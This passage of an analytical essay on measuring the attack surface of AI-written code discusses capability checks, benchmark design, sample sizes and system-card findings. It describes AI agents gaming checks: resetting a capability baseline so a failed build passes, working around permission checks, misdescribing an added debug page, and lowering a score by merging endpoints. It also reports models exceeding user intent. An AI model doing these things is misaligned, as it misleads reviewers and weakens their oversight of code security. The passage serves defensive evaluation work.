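5. Exploit tests attack every endpoint that is new or more exposed than before.

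For the password reset on the photo site, the developer might expect two public pages, permission to send email and no new packages. The pages have to be public because a member who has forgotten the password can't log in. A check that blocked every new public page would needlessly stop this change. Checking the code against the developer's expectations instead would let the two pages through but flag a third that displayed every member's email address.

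Some people won't know what a feature needs. The owner of the camera club's site, for example, might not realize that a password reset requires public pages. An agent could draft the list if somebody reads it before the agent writes the code. Otherwise the agent could add a debug page and then describe it as expected.

The second step needs the restriction on editing because an ordinary command makes capcheck accept a project's current capabilities as the new baseline. An agent trying to get a failed build to pass could run that command. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, the model worked around broken permission checks or launched other agents with the checks disabled. A team that uses agents heavily could still run into such a case, and keeping the baseline out of the agent's reach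 takes little effort.

A reviewer who sends code back to the agent should rerun all the checks on the revised version. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), four Claude models repaired their own Python programs. Depending on the model and the information it received, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one type of static-analysis warning that the program didn't have before. An agent asked to remove a debug page could similarly cause a check that passed the first time to fail.

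Even a good check produces many false alarms if unrequested exposure is rare. Suppose it occurs in 20 of every 1,000 changes, and the check catches 18 of those 20 but also flags 5% of the other 980. The reviewer gets 67 alerts, 49 of them false. That is manageable if each takes a minute to dismiss, but if reviewers get used to approving everything, they will approve some of the 18 real problems too. Alerts based on simple facts, such as "this change adds a public address", are quicker to check than alerts based on a rise in a weighted total.

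### Testing an agent before adopting it

Checking each change protects one project but does little to show which agent to buy or release. To decide that, a company or laboratory would need to give agents and people the same tasks and compare the results. The nearest existing test is FrontierCode, a set of 150 coding tasks from the AI company Cognition. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that it grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, including whether the change touches only what it needs to.

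FrontierCode's scope check can restrict which files a solution edits, how many lines it changes and which part of a file it affects. This should catch an agent that reorganizes half the program. But the photo site's debug page might need only five lines in the same file as the password-reset pages, so it could pass limits on files and size. A test of unrequested exposure would have to compare the endpoints, packages and permissions directly.

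The tasks should include some that need new endpoints, some that need none, and some where a shortcut is tempting, such as repairing a login that keeps failing. The testers have to choose the tasks before seeing who does badly. For each task, they would list the exposure that a good solution requires and any acceptable alternatives. For example, a password reset could reasonably use either the site's existing email code or a new package.

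FrontierCode has a good way to check such lists. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a different valid solution to see whether the grading wrongly rejects it. In a test of exposure, the bad solution could hide a debug feature inside a page that the task needs. This care takes time, and Lu and colleagues say maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 200 tasks of the same quality would take at least 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work.

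A company could save money by reusing tasks that its programmers have already finished. But a colleague has probably reviewed the programmers' code and removed some mistakes, so comparing it with an agent's first draft would be unfair. The testers should compare first drafts with first drafts, or put both through the same review. The people judging whether an addition was necessary shouldn't know who wrote it, and several of them should judge the same solutions so that the testers can see how often they disagree. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written pull requests, and the researchers separately adjusted for noise in the decisions.

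Testers should count exposure only from working solutions, because an agent that does nothing adds no exposure. But if people solve all the tasks and an agent solves only the easy ones, the agent may seem to add less exposure simply because hard tasks require more of it. Testers should therefore compare exposure on the tasks that both solved and separately report the share of tasks each solved.

Each agent should also attempt each task several times. Surikov ran 26 programming prompts ten times for each setup and graded every result as a pass, a partial improvement or a fail. On average, 81% of a prompt's runs gave its most common result, and only about eight of the 26 prompts gave the same result all ten times. Opus 4.8 wrote the safest first drafts, but Sonnet 4.6 was the best after automatic repair when it received the static-analysis warnings. A company should therefore test the model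 together with the coding tool, instructions and checks it plans to use.

The report should give required exposure, unrequested exposure and the flaw rate separately. Exploit tests can estimate the flaw rate, a probability that the attack-surface metric sets to 1. The figures below are invented. The last column multiplies the total exposure by the flaw rate.

| Who did the tasks | Required exposure per task | Unrequested exposure per task | Endpoints with an exploitable flaw | Expected risk per task |
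|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.17 |
| Agent B | 1.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.26 |
| People | 1.2 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.21 |

Agent B adds the least exposure but has the highest risk. A company using Agent A would want to remove unnecessary endpoints before merging, while one using Agent B would want to test the necessary ones more thoroughly. The last column is only a rough guide because it is based on the assumption that required and unrequested endpoints are equally likely to be flawed, and a debug page that skips the login is probably worse than average.

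The mix of tasks also affects the flaw rate. Zhao and colleagues report that 79.3% of the agents' working solutions were insecure in the 2026 version of SusVibes, the benchmark of features that people had first built insecurely. A company would get a better estimate of the rate in its ordinary work by using its own task list, including routine tasks.

### How many tasks, and what limit?

Measuring rare problems takes many test tasks. If an agent leaves no unrequested public endpoint in 300 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tasks). An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% rate and a 5% rate requires about 430 tasks per group. Detecting a gap as small as the one Singla and colleagues found in vulnerable package choices (2.46% for agents and 1.64% for people) would require about 4,700 choices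 from each group.

Most changes don't measurably affect security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no comments or discussion, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A random sample of 300 would contain only four or five with a net change. Testing riskier tasks is more informative, but the results no longer show how often problems occur in everyday work.

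Repeated attempts help less than additional tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to give similar results. The equivalent number of independent tasks is:

total attempts / (1 + (attempts per task − 1) × correlation)

Here the correlation measures how alike the attempts at one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 200 tasks, five attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 333 independent tasks.

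Giving people and agents the same tasks makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that out of 400 tasks, both add unrequested exposure on 10, only the agent on 30, and only the person on 10. The agent's rate is then 10% and the person's is 5%. The evidence of a difference comes from the 40 tasks where only one of them added exposure. If both were equally prone to add it, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance in only about one in 450 tests.

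A team has to decide for itself how much exposure is acceptable, because statistics can't settle that. It could require a person's approval for any serious exposure, such as a public endpoint with full control of the server. For lesser exposure, it could require the agent to do no worse than its programmers. But agents change how much code a team merges. If people add unrequested exposure in 5% of 100 monthly changes and an agent does so in 4% of 200, the service gains eight unwanted openings a month instead of five. To catch this increase, the team would need to set its limit per month rather than per change.

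Test results also go out of date whenever the company switches models or updates its coding tool. Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, describes a leaderboard for which the security company Endor Labs runs the same benchmark each time a new agent or model appears. A similar leaderboard would work for measuring exposure, though an agent could score well by finding the answers online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the updated benchmark gives a zero to runs that consulted sources containing the solution.

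### Lower scores without less exposure

An agent can also lower a program's score without making the program safer. Suppose it merges the service's six login-only endpoints into one that takes an extra parameter selecting which of the six jobs to do. The merged endpoint contributes 1 instead of 6, so the original score of 12 falls to 7, but members can still do everything they could before. The code may even be riskier if the merged endpoint has to run with the highest privileges that any of the six jobs needs.

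Counting jobs instead of addresses would remove this loophole. The SAP tool partly does this, because every input to a function adds to its score. But a programmer who packs two inputs into one bundle would cut a public function's damage potential from 70 to 35 without changing what an outsider can send. Anyone who pays or trains an agent according to the score should expect tricks like this. Using the score to find changes worth reading is safer than rewarding agents for lowering it.

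Small changes can also add up. If each change may raise the score by up to 10%, a service that starts at 12 can reach about 81 after 20 changes (12 × 1.1²⁰) without breaking the rule. Tools that reset their baseline after each approval have the same weakness. Comparing every version with a fixed one, such as the last major release, would show the whole increase, and the team could then decide whether to keep all the new endpoints.

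### What system cards measure

Recent system cards, which describe the tests AI laboratories ran on a model around its release, include tests of related behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, including taking actions the user hadn't asked for, though the rates were low. A separate test measured whether the model could finish a task without overwriting the user's changes.

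OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI cautions that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. None of the seven main safety findings at the start of the card concerns how exposed Astra's code is to attack.

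These tests mostly concern what an agent does while it works. An agent could stay within its permissions, delete nothing and still leave a public debug page in the finished program. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, such as sandboxing the agent and limiting its network access, have the same gap because they restrict the agent, not the program it builds.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has a section called "Secure and defensive coding", but that section measures how often the model's safeguards wrongly block defensive security work. The card also covers scope to some extent by reporting results on FrontierCode, though that benchmark combines scope with many other qualities in one score.

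AI laboratories already have much of what they would need to measure the attack surface of AI-written code. If OpenAI can rerun 54,000 coding tasks, it could save the finished programs and automatically compare their endpoints, packages and permissions with those of the original programs. Deciding what each task required would take the most work, but a random sample of a few hundred tasks would be enough to detect a large difference between two models.
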